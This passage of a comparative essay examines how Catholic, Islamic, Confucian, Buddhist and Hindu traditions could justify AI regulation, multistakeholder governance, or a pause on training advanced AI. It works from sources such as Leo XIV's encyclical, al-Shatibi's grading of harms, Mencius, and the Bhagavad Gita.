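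Catholics can also reject a pause while accepting all of Leo's principles. The Second Vatican Council taught that believers may sincerely disagree about practical political solutions, and Leo warns that any statement about AI may quickly become outdated. Opponents of a pause can cite Leo, who calls development "both a duty and a right" and says innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. A Catholic doctor in a poor country might conclude that delay would withhold goods meant for everyone.

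Leo could reply that not everyone is getting those goods now. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports his August 2026 warning that AI risked becoming a form of "economic colonialism" that widens the gap between rich and poor nations. But his warning is a better argument for sharing AI than for slowing it down.

### What Leo has said since

Wysocki (2026) wrote in mid-September that Pope Leo had been talking about an AI pause long before the recent uproar (*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*). Whether he had depends on whether "slowing things down" counts as a pause.

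On 28 September, as he flew home from France, reporters asked Leo what the United States and China should do to prevent a catastrophe. AP's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* quotes him as saying that the experts' concerns were not "fake news" and that "we need to sit down and talk". He wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to examine together what was already happening and what might come. He also said he wasn't in "panic mode". 24 Chasa's *Папа Лъв XIV призова опасенията за изкуствения интелект да се приемат сериозно* adds that he was relatively optimistic, because he thought enough people were willing to look beyond power and who gets there first.

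In these remarks he accepted that the danger might be real and asked for something like multistakeholder talks, but not for a pause. Two Catholic AI experts told Christian that the industry's appeals for a slowdown were worth heeding, but their personal judgment has far less authority than an encyclical.

Pope Leo XIV has been more alarmed about weapons. At the encyclical's launch in May, he said he had heard "very troubling voices" about autonomous weapons that were practically beyond human power to govern (OSV News, *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*, 2026). A Catholic could cite this much more easily to support a ban on such weapons than a halt on training chatbots.

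### Whether the argument needs God or human rights

Parts of the argument depend on theology to different degrees. Subsidiarity needs almost none, since nobody has to believe in the Trinity to think people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Dignity can also be defended without theology. In paragraph 56, Leo XIV follows his predecessor, Francis, in holding that reason can discover universal values by seriously examining human nature. The claim about property depends on theology most. Without the premise that God gave the earth to everyone, a critic can ask why owners owe the rest of humanity anything, and Leo's point about the many contributors to data answers only part of that question.

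For Catholics, the theology is essential because it explains why people keep their dignity even when they are useless to everyone else or a majority votes against them. Leo fears that if people stop looking for a foundation for rights, the powerful may one day deny those rights after winning an "apparent consensus" from frightened or manipulated populations. Philosophers who doubt that agreement makes a rule right have much the same worry.

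The pope warmly praises the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but he treats rights as an expression of dignity, which comes earlier in his argument. Without his five paragraphs on human rights, he could still argue for regulation from the common good, the purpose of property and subsidiarity. The encyclical therefore offers the independent Catholic argument that the Rome Call lacked.

His list of rights also differs from a secular campaigner's. It starts with a right to life from conception, which rules out abortion. He and the campaigner could support the same AI law in the name of human rights while disagreeing about what those rights are.

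Most Catholics now live in Latin America, Africa and Asia, but their Church's doctrine took shape largely in Europe, so non-Catholics have little reason to stop objecting that Catholic arguments are Western in origin. Muslim jurists developed their methods mostly outside Europe.

### The tools of Islamic law

Islamic law starts from the Qur'an and from reports of what Muhammad said and did, and AI appears in neither. For new subjects, jurists use more general tools, several of which Sunni scholars developed in detail. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek et al., 2026), written for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation in North America, applies many of these tools to AI. It offers a method and leaves most verdicts to further work by jurists and technical experts, so it is better evidence of how Muslim scholars might reason than of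 what Islam requires.

The broadest Islamic argument draws on the purposes of the law (*maqasid*). Classical jurists concluded that God's law protects five things: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (Uriawan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) adds honour as a sixth, since a fake video can ruin people's reputations without injuring them or taking their money. Jurists also rank benefits as necessities, needs or improvements. For example, a vaccine that stops a plague protects a necessity, while an app for booking vaccinations is an improvement.

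In Islamic law, a public interest (*maslaha*) is a benefit that serves the law's purposes. Many jurists appeal to it on questions that the Quran and hadith don't address, but they disagree about how much it can justify. The fourteenth-century jurist al-Tufi gave public interest priority over specific texts in worldly matters, which most other jurists thought went much too far.

In a well-known saying, Muhammad forbade both causing harm and returning it. One of the jurists' maxims about harm is that preventing it takes precedence over securing benefits. The classical example is the Qur'an's verdict that wine and gambling have some benefit but more sin. Another maxim is that people must accept a private injury to prevent a public one. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s illustrated this with a ban on incompetent doctors, which takes away their livelihoods to protect patients' lives.

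Blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*) goes further by letting jurists forbid something harmless in itself if it leads to harm. Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century jurist from Muslim Spain, graded such cases by how likely the harm is. The AI cases in the table are invented for comparison.

| Likelihood of harm | Classical example | Ruling | Comparable AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically certain | Digging a pit outside the door of a dark house | Forbidden | Giving a hacking model to a gang that has announced its target |
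| Probable | Selling weapons during a civil war | Generally forbidden | Releasing a tool designed to make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Common, but not probable | Credit sales that can disguise a loan at interest | Disputed | Releasing a general image model that some users will turn to fraud |
| Rare | Growing grapes that somebody might make into wine | Permitted | Releasing a translation model |

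In the disputed case, a trader sells a customer a horse for 120 coins, payable next year, and immediately buys it back for 100 in cash. The customer has in effect borrowed 100 coins and owes 120, though the arrangement is formally two sales. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who founded two of the four Sunni schools of law, forbade it because people often used it to evade the ban on interest. Al-Shafi'i, the founder of a third, judged each sale by its outward form and allowed it. Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century jurist, rejected blocking the means altogether because he thought jurists had no right to forbid what God had allowed.

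The last tool is consultation (*shura*), which bears mostly on who should decide.

### Deriving consultation and regulation

A Muslim argument for multistakeholder governance could go like this:

1. In the Qur'an, God tells Muhammad to consult his companions, and describes believers as people who conduct their affairs by consultation.
2. If even a prophet had to consult, ordinary rulers and chief executives have more reason to.
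3. Decisions about advanced AI affect almost everyone and need knowledge that no single group has.
4. The people who make these decisions should therefore consult experts and the people affected.

A jurist could object that the verses are about Muslims consulting one another, not about governments meeting American technology companies. But there is a precedent for working with outsiders. Before Islam, several clans in Mecca swore to defend anyone wronged in the city. Muhammad took part, and according to Muslim tradition he later said he would join such a pact again if invited.

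Muslim scholars disagree about whether the result of a consultation is binding. The Quranic verse that tells Muhammad to consult also tells him to trust in God once he has decided. Many classical scholars inferred that a ruler must listen but may then decide for himself, while many modern scholars think he must follow the majority. The UN's Global Dialogue, where participants exchange views without writing rules, already satisfies the classical reading, but only the modern reading supports governments making rules together.

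The argument for regulation is stronger:

1. Governments have a duty to protect life, intellect, property and the other purposes of the law.
2. Careless development or release of advanced AI can damage them.
3. People must accept a private injury to prevent a public one, so developers may have to bear some costs.
4. A ruler may restrict even permitted acts when the public interest requires it.
5. Governments may therefore demand tests and safeguards, and make developers pay for the harm they cause.

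AbuTaleb and colleagues develop the last point. Classical jurists distinguished between someone who causes harm directly and someone who sets it in motion. An AI model can't be either, because it has no will or moral agency, so the blame falls on the programmer, the company or the user, depending on how the harm came about. The paper compares developers to doctors, whom Islamic law held liable for foreseeable harm. A company therefore couldn't escape liability by arguing that its model had acted unpredictably. AbuTaleb and colleagues also expect little from voluntary restraint, because competition discourages it, and they cite Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitment to hold back on its own.

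Regulation is easiest to justify when the harm is already happening. Uriawan and colleagues argue for preventive rules against deepfakes, which Indonesians already encounter as fake pornography, fraud and imitations of public figures' voices. Their study reviews only ten publications, chosen partly because they discuss Islamic values, so it was almost certain to find those values helpful. But a jurist can see without the review that a tool made for such purposes belongs near the top of al-Shatibi's scale.

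### Deriving a pause, and where jurists could refuse

A jurist could derive a pause from the same tools:

1. Life is one of the necessities that the law protects.
2. Training systems much more capable than today's could lead to mass death.
3. Jurists may forbid a permitted act that leads to a grave harm.
4. The benefits of having these systems sooner are mostly needs or improvements, and preventing harm comes first.
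5. Developers should therefore stop training them until the danger becomes remote.

Muhammad set a precedent for giving up something good for this sort of reason. He decided against rebuilding the Kaaba, the shrine at Mecca, on its original foundations because he feared for the faith of recent converts, even though rebuilding it would have been religiously preferable. In Islamic law a ruling generally lapses when the reason for it disappears, so developers could resume work once the harm became rare. The argument therefore would not justify a permanent ban.

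The claim about mass death is the most obvious one to reject. Al-Shatibi could grade how likely digging a pit or growing grapes was to cause harm because people had long experience of both. Nobody has experience of an AI system killing millions of people, so a jurist would have to ask experts, who disagree. If the jurist settled on a one-in-ten chance, training the system would fall in the lower half of the table, where jurists either disagree about the act or permit it.

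A supporter of the pause could reply that the severity of a harm matters as well as its likelihood. If only likelihood mattered, a merchant could store gunpowder in a crowded market, since explosions are rare. AbuTaleb and colleagues consider severity and the number of people affected when they set priorities, and they allow restrictions on harms that are not "immediate or certain". They apply such a restriction in their main example, whether AI may issue fatwas (religious legal opinions). They let scholars use AI to search texts but forbid it to issue opinions, partly because Muslims might gradually get used to seeking guidance from machines. If a harm that speculative can justify a prohibition, the risk of mass death can surely justify a pause. But a cautious enough jurist could use the same standard to forbid almost anything new.

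Al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, set a much stricter standard for a case in which an enemy army advances behind Muslim captives, and the defenders must either shoot through the captives or lose the whole community. He allowed them to shoot only because the danger threatened a necessity, was practically certain and affected everyone. It seems reasonable to demand less certainty before delaying a training run than before killing innocent people, so a pause might be justified even though, as its opponents could point out, the danger from AI isn't certain.

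AbuTaleb and colleagues also make factual assumptions that pause campaigners would dispute, namely that companies can constrain AI through design and that harm generally comes from releasing immature systems. If they are right, safeguards and liability should be enough. July's attack doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI had deliberately switched some safeguards off.

A jurist might instead start from the presumption of permissibility, which holds that worldly things are allowed until there is evidence against them. *What Makes Work “Good” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2023) finds no insurmountable barrier in the Islamic tradition to using AI at work, provided people take precautions, and points to the automata that thrived in Islamic civilisation. AbuTaleb and colleagues recall that in the early twentieth century some influential scholars suspected that the radio was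 sorcery. King Abdulaziz ibn Saud helped to win them over by having reciters read the Qur'an in Mecca while the scholars listened in Riyadh, more than 500 miles away.

The radio example is a good reason not to ban what one doesn't understand. But AbuTaleb and colleagues give an opposite example, social media, which Muslim scholars mostly responded to after people had formed their habits. The presumption also only puts the burden of proof on supporters of a pause. If they can show that the danger is serious, the presumption is no longer a reason to allow the training.

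The duty to seek knowledge could also be a ground for refusal. Al-Ghazali counted medicine and arithmetic as communal duties, which means the whole community is at fault if nobody learns them. A jurist could say the same of AI, especially if it might cure diseases. But Muhammad prayed for protection from knowledge that brings no benefit. Learning how to control AI is also a form of knowledge, and researchers could still study existing models during a halt on training larger ones.

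The objection I find hardest to answer is that a general halt on training would keep Muslim-majority countries dependent on a few mostly American companies. AbuTaleb and colleagues want these countries to avoid that dependence by building their own computing clusters and models. A halt would prevent this and leave the American companies with the models they already have. A jurist could then use the principle of blocking the means against the halt itself, because it would lead to lasting dependence. Supporters could meet much of this objection by proposing to halt only the training of systems more capable than any that exist today, which would let developers in Cairo or Jakarta catch up.

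## Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu arguments

Catholics and Muslims can usually start from a recognised method for applying old principles to new cases. Confucians, Buddhists and Hindus have legal and monastic codes too, but on a subject like AI they mostly argue from virtues, from an account of why people suffer, or from duties that depend on a person's place in society. Very few of them have written about halting the training of advanced AI. A Confucian or Hindu argument about a pause is therefore usually a reconstruction that starts from premises the tradition's writers hold and adds steps they haven't taken.

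### Confucian duties of government

Humaneness (*ren*) is the central Confucian virtue, and P. C. Chang wanted it in Article 1 of the Universal Declaration. It means caring about other people, beginning with one's family and extending outwards. Mencius, who developed Confucius's teaching in the fourth century BCE, thought everyone has the beginnings of it, because anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm.

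People put humaneness into practice through ritual propriety (*li*). The word first referred to religious and court ceremonies, but Jecker and Chung explain in *Lessons from li* that Confucians now apply it to everyday dealings with parents, teachers, friends and neighbours. On many Confucian accounts, people become full persons by performing their roles in these relationships well.

Harmony allows for disagreement. In the *Zuo Zhuan*, an early chronicle, a minister compares harmony to soup, which a cook makes by balancing ingredients that taste different. He compares a courtier who repeats whatever the ruler says to a cook who seasons water with water.

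Mencius also held that the people matter more than their ruler. He told King Hui of Liang that a ruler who lets his subjects starve and blames the harvest is like a man who stabs someone and blames the knife. From this a Confucian can argue for government regulation quite easily:

1. Rulers hold power for the sake of the people's welfare.
2. They are to blame for harm they could have prevented as well as for harm they cause.
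3. Companies competing for profit may release AI that destroys livelihoods or lives.
4. Governments should therefore supervise these companies, and appoint officials who are able enough to do it.

The argument depends on the second premise. A government that let a company release a dangerous model and then blamed the company would be like a person who stabs someone and blames the knife.

Confucians disagree about how much law can achieve. Confucius said that when rulers govern by decrees and punishments, people learn to avoid punishment but feel no shame, whereas virtue and ritual teach them to correct themselves. Xunzi, in the third century BCE, had a darker view of human nature and trusted fixed standards more. Someone who sides with Confucius would expect a company governed only by fines to become good at avoiding fines. Mowshowitz describes this sort of behaviour in a complaint about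 Anthropic's two safety frameworks. The Confucian remedy would be to care about the character of the people who run the company as well as the wording of the statute.

### Rights in reserve

In a 1999 essay, the Hong Kong political theorist Joseph Chan argued that Confucians can accept human rights as a fallback. Members of a loving family don't cite their rights to decide who washes the dishes, but a woman whose husband beats her needs protection that doesn't depend on his affection. Citizens need the same protection from officials who lack virtue. Confucius preferred reconciliation to lawsuits, but Chan denies that this meant people should put up with abuse. He also denies that Confucian duties exist only within roles, since Mencius thought anyone would feel compassion for a child about to fall into a well, even a stranger's child.

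This gives rights a smaller place than UNESCO's Recommendation does. Chan values free speech, for example, mainly because it helps people correct their rulers and their own mistaken beliefs. His essay is too old to discuss advanced AI, but a reader could extend its argument to it. People harmed by a model would first seek a settlement with the developer and could then insist on compensation as a right. Safety tests wouldn't need a basis in rights, because under Mencius's argument officials already owe them to the public.

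Some admirers of Confucius do not accept even this much. Jecker and Chung quote Henry Rosemont, an American scholar of Confucianism, who traces human rights to a Western picture of people as "freely-choosing autonomous individuals". If he is right, Chan's fallback brings a foreign idea of the person into Confucianism. A Confucian who rejected the fallback for that reason could still accept Mencius's case for regulation.

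### Who gets a hearing, and when to wait

The comparison with soup suggests that rulers should listen to people who disagree with them, and Confucian officials had a duty to criticise a ruler who went wrong. But rulers can listen to people without letting them write the rules. When King Hui hoped that Mencius had come to profit his kingdom, Mencius replied that a state is in danger once everyone asks what will profit them. His warning is a reason not to let AI companies write the rules, since a company that answers to shareholders has to keep asking what will profit it.

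A Confucian would therefore probably accept multistakeholder governance if the participants argued for the public good, treated one another with courtesy and left an able government responsible for the decision. The UN's Global Dialogue could meet the last condition, because it leaves governments free to decide.

Jecker and Chung want international guidance on AI to draw on many traditions. They criticise the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI in health for making the protection of individual autonomy its first principle and neglecting the relationships in which people use AI. They call their argument Confucian-inspired because *li* teaches tolerance, humility and civility. Their formal version, however, depends on epistemic justice, the principle that people shouldn't give Western beliefs too much credibility and other beliefs too little. That principle owes more to recent Western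 philosophy than to Confucius, who thought some ways of life were better than others. A Confucian could be tolerant and civil towards libertarians without wanting the guidance to include their values.

Their paper covers health guidance and social robots, and doesn't discuss a pause. But it records a disagreement that could matter later, about whether a robot could ever be a person. One view is that people are persons only through their relationships, in which case a robot might become a person too. The other is that being a person takes sincere effort to become virtuous, which would rule out today's robots.

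Whether to pause AI is mostly a matter of what Mencius called discretion (*quan*), the weighing of circumstances against a rule. Propriety forbade men and women to touch hands, but when someone asked Mencius whether a man should therefore let his sister-in-law drown, he answered that only a wolf would do so.

Supporters of a pause could cite Mencius's advice to King Hui to keep fine-meshed nets out of the ponds and allow timber cutting only in season, so that fish and wood would never run out. Opponents could cite Confucius, who said that a government with a large population should make the people rich and then educate them, since AI might help with both. Neither passage settles whether to pause, which depends on how dangerous the next model is and whether other countries would stop too. Confucian thinkers offer more guidance on who should decide, namely officials with knowledge and good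 character. A Confucian who thought the available officials lacked both would have reason to distrust their decision, whether or not they chose to pause.

### All under heaven

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has built a theory of world government on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". The rulers of the Zhou dynasty used this idea about 3,000 years ago to justify their authority over many peoples. Zhao thinks today's international institutions fail because they represent states, and each state puts itself first. He argues that an alliance of some states treats the others as outsiders, who may then become enemies. He concludes that the world needs institutions that treat nobody as an outsider and judge policies by the interest of the whole. He also proposes a test he calls Confucian improvement, under which a change counts as better only if everyone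 gains. This is stricter than the test economists often use, which requires only that someone gains and nobody loses.

Zhao's case for *tianxia* could justify a global authority over advanced AI. It would also count against Amodei's plan to begin with companies in democratic countries, because that plan starts by dividing the world into insiders and outsiders. Zhao has written elsewhere about the dangers of AI, but his case for *tianxia* concerns world order in general, so applying it to an AI authority is a reconstruction.

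Critics object that *tianxia* is hierarchical. The Zhou king stood at the centre, with ranks of lords below him, and later dynasties expected tribute from their neighbours. The political scientist William Callahan argues that Zhao's system could replace Western dominance with Chinese dominance. Zhao replies that *tianxia* would belong to no single country and that countries would join voluntarily.

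His reply explains who owns the system better than how it would work. Somebody has to decide what is in the whole world's interest, and if the authority ordered a Vietnamese developer to stop, the developer might have nowhere to appeal, because the system has no outside. The Chinese historian Xu Jilin has proposed a "new *tianxia*" with no centre and no ranks, which would be easier to justify under Forst's standard because no country would claim a privilege over the rest. Xu would still have to explain how such a system could make a powerful country obey.

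### Confucian argument and Chinese policy

One cannot predict what the Chinese government will do from these arguments alone. Ziesche (2023), in *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, reports the view that China's AI policy comes from Confucian values such as virtuous government and social harmony, and European policy from the Enlightenment. But Ziesche notes that China's eight official principles for AI, which include harmony, fairness and respect for privacy, resemble Western ones. If so, their wording is weak evidence of a Confucian origin. The Communist Party also campaigned against Confucius in the 1970s, long before its leaders began to praise harmony.

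Confucian premises can also be used against the Chinese government. Chan and the Confucian philosopher Tu Weiming disagreed with Chinese leaders who dismissed worldwide norms as incompatible with their traditions, and Peetush (2003), in *Cultural Diversity, Non-Western Communities, and Human Rights*, cites both against those leaders. Mencius thought a tyrant no longer deserved the name of king. China's diplomatic position on AI is therefore evidence of what one state accepts, and a Confucian might agree with it or condemn it.

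### Buddhist reasons for restraint

Buddhists start from suffering, which they trace to craving, the thirst for things that can't give lasting satisfaction. They aim to end suffering for all sentient beings, including animals, and non-harm (*ahimsa*) follows from that aim. They also teach dependent origination, the doctrine that everything depends on causes and conditions to exist.

The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom applies these ideas to technology. In an interview with The Good Robot, he says that compassion comes from seeing that all things are connected and that there is no permanent self at their centre. Ziesche summarises Hongladarom's 2020 work as a call for everyone involved with AI to keep improving themselves until they have eliminated suffering. Engineers would have to do more than pass a safety test to meet this standard, but it does not yet include guidance for legislatures.

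Dependent origination makes it harder for a developer to blame the user. When someone commits fraud with an AI model, the fraud also depends on the investors who funded the model, the engineers who trained it and the manager who released it. On a Buddhist view, each of them supplied a condition for the harm and has some reason to stop supplying it. Hongladarom gives the general premise, but the inference from it to a manager's duty to delay a release is a reconstruction.

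Peter Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, concentrates on craving. In Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, the argument runs as follows:

1. Digital platforms make money by capturing attention, which also gives them data about what people want.
2. AI systems use the data to predict and shape those wants, and so strengthen craving.
3. People who can't control their attention can't freely form intentions, so they lose the difference between choice and compulsion.
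4. Buddhist practice begins with freeing one's attention, so these systems attack the means of escaping suffering.

Hershock distinguishes what engineers call the alignment problem, which is to make AI do what its designers and users want, from what he calls the "alignment predicament", in which people want conflicting things and AI amplifies the conflict. The predicament worries him more. An AI model that always followed instructions could make it worse, so a company would not resolve his concern by proving that its model will stay under human control.

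He is more cautious about remedies, and in this essay he asks for neither a law nor a pause. He hopes that AI will help to end hunger and give everyone healthcare. Instead of a single worldwide code, he wants a "global ethical ecosystem" in which traditions improve one another, as species do in a healthy forest but not in a zoo. This favours multistakeholder governance, provided that the participants can change the outcome and are not merely heard before a company does as it planned.

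A Buddhist teacher writing in Tricycle, an American Buddhist magazine, compares AI to nuclear power, which the United States adopted without a plan for the waste. The teacher recommends *appamada*, or vigilance, which means watching for the harm one does and changing course. The teacher also asks the people driving AI development to cooperate as physicists do at CERN, the European laboratory that many countries share.

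A Buddhist could use vigilance and the critique of craving to argue for a pause. Companies race because they crave profit or dominance, and craving clouds their judgement. People who may be about to cause terrible suffering, and who know their judgement is poor, should stop until they can see clearly. Developers should therefore stop training more capable systems until they no longer act under the pressure of the race. This condition is stricter than proof of safety because it concerns motives, and it would be very hard to verify.

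Other Buddhists could refuse on the same grounds. If suffering is what matters, people who are hungry or ill also suffer from a delay. Including all sentient beings makes the calculation harder still, since animals might suffer or benefit from advanced AI, as could AI systems themselves if they ever became sentient. In practice, monks and lay Buddhists in East Asia have pragmatically embraced AI, mostly as users, according to Travagnin's *Should Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* (2026).

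Some Buddhist premises can weaken the case for protecting privacy. Ziesche describes an argument that worrying about privacy is a mistake, because there is no permanent self whose privacy anyone could invade. Most Buddhists would probably reply that a woman whose employer reads her messages suffers whether or not she has a permanent self. Their case against surveillance is therefore safer if it rests on suffering than on the doctrine of non-self.

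### Whether compassion can punish

The penalties that regulation needs are awkward for Buddhists, whose first two precepts are to abstain from taking life and from taking what is not given. Powell, an American libertarian, argues in *Buddhist Ethics Does Not Advocate State Action* that these precepts rule out most regulation. In Powell's example, someone who refuses to pay a fine must go to court, someone who refuses to go to court faces arrest, and someone who fights off the police may die. Powell concludes that every law rests on a threat of violence, which the state funds with taxes that many people didn't give freely.

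Powell anticipates the objection that voters don't hurt anybody themselves. He answers with the Buddha's rule that monks may not eat meat if they have seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because meat always requires a death, whereas a regulator can fine companies for decades without killing anyone. His argument also counts against laws that forbid murder, and few Buddhists want to repeal those.

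The early discourses don't settle the dispute because they give little attention to political theory, as Analayo observes in *The Repercussions of Lack of Proper Governance*. But one of them, the *Aggañña Sutta*, describes the origin of government. In Dhamma.gift's English version, people gather rice for each meal until a lazy person takes enough for two. Others copy him and store rice for two days, then four, then eight, and the rice stops growing back. They divide the land into plots, somebody steals from a neighbour's plot, and the rest beat him. In the end they ask the most capable person among them to censure wrongdoers and banish those who deserve it, and they call him the People's Choice and give him a share of the rice in return.

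The hoarding resembles the race between AI companies, each of which stocks up on chips because the others do. The story is also a partial reply to Powell, because the people agreed to the ruler's powers and pay. Modern taxpayers have usually made no such agreement, so his point about taxes still partly holds.

Later Buddhists disagreed about punishment. Zimmermann's *Only a Fool Becomes a King* collects Indian texts that range from rejecting all punishment to requiring it. The last column of the table is a reconstruction of what each text would allow a government to do to an AI company that broke a safety law.

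| Text or author | View of punishment | Possible penalty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Story of Prince Temiya | Kings go to hell for punishing robbers, so the prince pretends to be deaf, dumb and lame to avoid the throne | None |
| Candrakirti, seventh century | The king alone bears the guilt for violence from which others benefit; even banishment does harm | None |
| Nagarjuna, second century | A king should punish as a parent does, to improve the offender; he may banish murderers but not kill or torment them | Loss of its licence |
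| *Bodhisattvabhumi*, an early Mahayana work | Failing to punish someone who would benefit is itself an offence; lesser offenders go into exile for a time, grave ones for good | Suspension, then a permanent ban |
| *Golden Light Sutra* | A king who overlooks crimes brings famine and invasion on his country | Any appropriate penalty |

Nagarjuna's position is the most useful for regulation because he allows coercion but limits it. Kovan (2026), in *Preserving justice*, adds that Buddhist writers worried that too much lenience might encourage lawlessness, and saw punishment mainly as a way to show that actions have consequences. Modern Buddhist activists have kept much of this outlook. According to Ethics & International Affairs (2017), they reject punishment as revenge but typically accept it as a deterrent.

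Another story in Zimmermann's survey shows how a badly designed penalty can backfire. A king learns that a thief stole because he was poor, and gives him money. Other people then steal to get paid. The king switches to executing thieves, and robbers start killing their victims so nobody can report them. A law that ruined any company after an accident could similarly lead companies to hide accidents.

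An ethic centred on suffering can therefore justify coercive law if the law aims to protect people and reform offenders, and if its penalties are as mild as will work. A Buddhist who follows Candrakirti would reject even this, but could still ask companies to voluntarily stop training dangerous models. For such a Buddhist, a voluntary pause is easier to justify than any regulation, whereas regulation is usually the easier of the two to justify.

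### Duty and the holding together of the world

For Hindus, dharma is both the moral order and the duties that maintain it. The Conversation's *How AI could change our relationship with religion* lists it as one of the four aims of human life, alongside prosperity, pleasure and liberation. Many duties depend on a person's position, and the classical king's main duty was to protect his subjects.

Classical Hindu writers mostly did not share the Buddhists' scruples about force. The *Manusmriti*, an influential law book that Zimmermann quotes, warns that without punishment the strong would grill the weak "like fish on a spit". In the epic *Mahabharata*, a king who gives up punishing goes to hell, whereas Prince Temiya feared he would go to hell for punishing. A Hindu can therefore justify regulating powerful companies directly from the ruler's duty to protect the weak. But the *Manusmriti* also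 ranks people by caste, so a low-caste Hindu may not want to use it to decide who rules.

The *Bhagavad Gita*, part of the *Mahabharata*, adds the idea of *lokasamgraha*, the welfare or holding together of the world. The warrior Arjuna refuses to fight his relatives. The god Krishna tells him to do his duty for the sake of *lokasamgraha*, without attachment to the results, and says that ordinary people follow the example of great men.

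Someone could use this passage to argue that the heads of AI companies should hold back from any system that could tear the world apart. They are powerful people whom others copy. If they train a dangerous model to beat their rivals, they act from attachment to what they will gain, and they teach their rivals to do the same. This argument gives a company a reason to stop even if it stops alone, because its example may have an effect that its absence from the race would not. Whether Google would follow the example is a question of fact that can't be answered from the *Gita*.

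The passage supports the opposite conclusion just as well. Krishna argues against withdrawal and tells Arjuna that putting down his weapons would be a failure of duty. A researcher who could cure a disease with advanced AI but gives up the work for fear of the consequences might be making Arjuna's mistake. Both arguments are reconstructions, and both depend on what holds the world together.

In *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2024), the religious leader Chinmay Pandya, whose movement claims 100 million members, argues both for developing AI and for caution. He supports development as a form of *seva*, or selfless service, since better medicine and farming would help everyone. He urges caution to protect free will. Spiritual progress requires people to make their own choices and answer for them, so AI that makes their decisions threatens both dharma and liberation. He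 also fears that people will lose their sense of purpose. He writes about AI in general and recommends ethical frameworks, education and cooperation across disciplines, which are much weaker measures than a pause.

Ziesche reports another Hindu test, under which the motive, means and consequences of an action must all be righteous. If a company wants to cure cancer but trains its model on poor data, and so discriminates against some patients, its motive passes but its means and consequences fail. Good intentions are therefore a weak defence under this test, for regulators as well as companies.

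*Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists* (Katir, 2026), an article in the magazine *Hinduism Today*, makes the most direct Hindu argument for developing advanced AI. Katir expects machines to do the work that 95 per cent of people now do, which would give ordinary families the time for meditation that only renunciates used to have. Pandya fears that the same change will leave people with nothing to live for. Katir considers an AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist's engineered disease, but calls it "profoundly unlikely" because the gods guide the world as captains steer a ship.

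Katir's reassurance depends entirely on that premise, and Hindus have reason to doubt it. He supports it by quoting the *Mrigendra Agama*, a text of the worshippers of Shiva whose authority other Hindus needn't accept. Divine guidance also didn't prevent the terrible war in the *Mahabharata*, in which Krishna himself took part. Katir then weakens his own case by saying that human beings survived the nuclear age because they set up treaties and institutions. If the gods guide humanity through treaties, a Hindu who trusts the gods has a reason to support a treaty on AI.

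### Rights without separate selves

Peetush looks for norms that Buddhists, Hindus and Jains could all derive from *ahimsa* and compassion. This resembles Taylor's Thai example, but Peetush also gives a Hindu argument. According to Advaita, or non-dualist, philosophy, every self is ultimately identical with Brahman, the single reality behind all things, so if I torture you, I ultimately harm myself. Buddhists can't say this, because they deny that there is a permanent self, but they can say that your suffering and mine are interconnected. Followers of both doctrines can conclude that nobody may enslave or torture anyone, and that people have a duty to help those who lack food, clothing or shelter.

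Western liberals usually justify the same norms on the grounds that individuals are separate and need protection from one another. Like Taylor, Peetush thinks this difference in justification does no harm. But he would change parts of the Universal Declaration. He doubts that individual property ownership is a basic human need, and he notes that basing morality on the dignity of the human person leaves out other living things.

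Peetush's argument doesn't work for every Hindu or Jain. Dualist Hindu philosophers hold that souls remain distinct from God and from each other. Jains believe in countless separate souls, yet few people take more care to avoid harming insects. He partly allows for this by presenting his account as a broad sketch. Belief in oneness can also make killing seem less serious, as when Krishna reassures Arjuna that nobody can kill the soul. Compassion is therefore a safer premise than oneness, and members of all three religions already accept it.

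Peetush, writing in 2003, doesn't mention AI. If his argument works, it extends easily to laws that require developers to prevent serious harm and compensate victims, whatever country the victims live in. It would support a pause only if there were good evidence that the next systems threaten people's lives or basic needs, and anyone using it to defend a pause would also have to consider the people those systems might feed or cure.

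The argument may be more useful for justifying multistakeholder governance, because of how Gandhi used it. In speeches in 1927, which Peetush quotes, Gandhi attacked the caste system on the grounds that Advaita "excludes totally any idea of superiority". He said he had opposed Brahmins who claimed to be superior by birth and those who claimed to be superior because of their "subsequently acquired knowledge". AI companies sometimes suggest that they should write the rules because they understand the technology. A Hindu who agrees with Gandhi could take their advice about how a model works and still insist that a farmer in Bihar has as much right as the companies do to help decide what it may be used for.

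## African and Indigenous arguments

Gandhi's argument supports giving a farmer in Bihar a say in how companies use AI, but it doesn't explain how billions of people could decide anything together. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu worked on that problem for single countries. Indigenous peoples have pressed governments to adopt a rule that lets a community refuse consent.

"African" and "Indigenous" each cover many traditions. Africans speak about 2,000 languages, and the UN counts about 5,000 Indigenous peoples in about 90 countries. An argument based on a Zulu saying doesn't give a Berber a reason from her own tradition, and we can't infer what the Sámi think from a Māori principle about data.

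### Becoming a person through others

Ubuntu is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and people usually explain it with the saying that a person is a person through other persons. The saying is partly a description, since nobody learns to speak or think alone. It is also an ideal, in which people become more fully human by living well with others and fall short by exploiting them.

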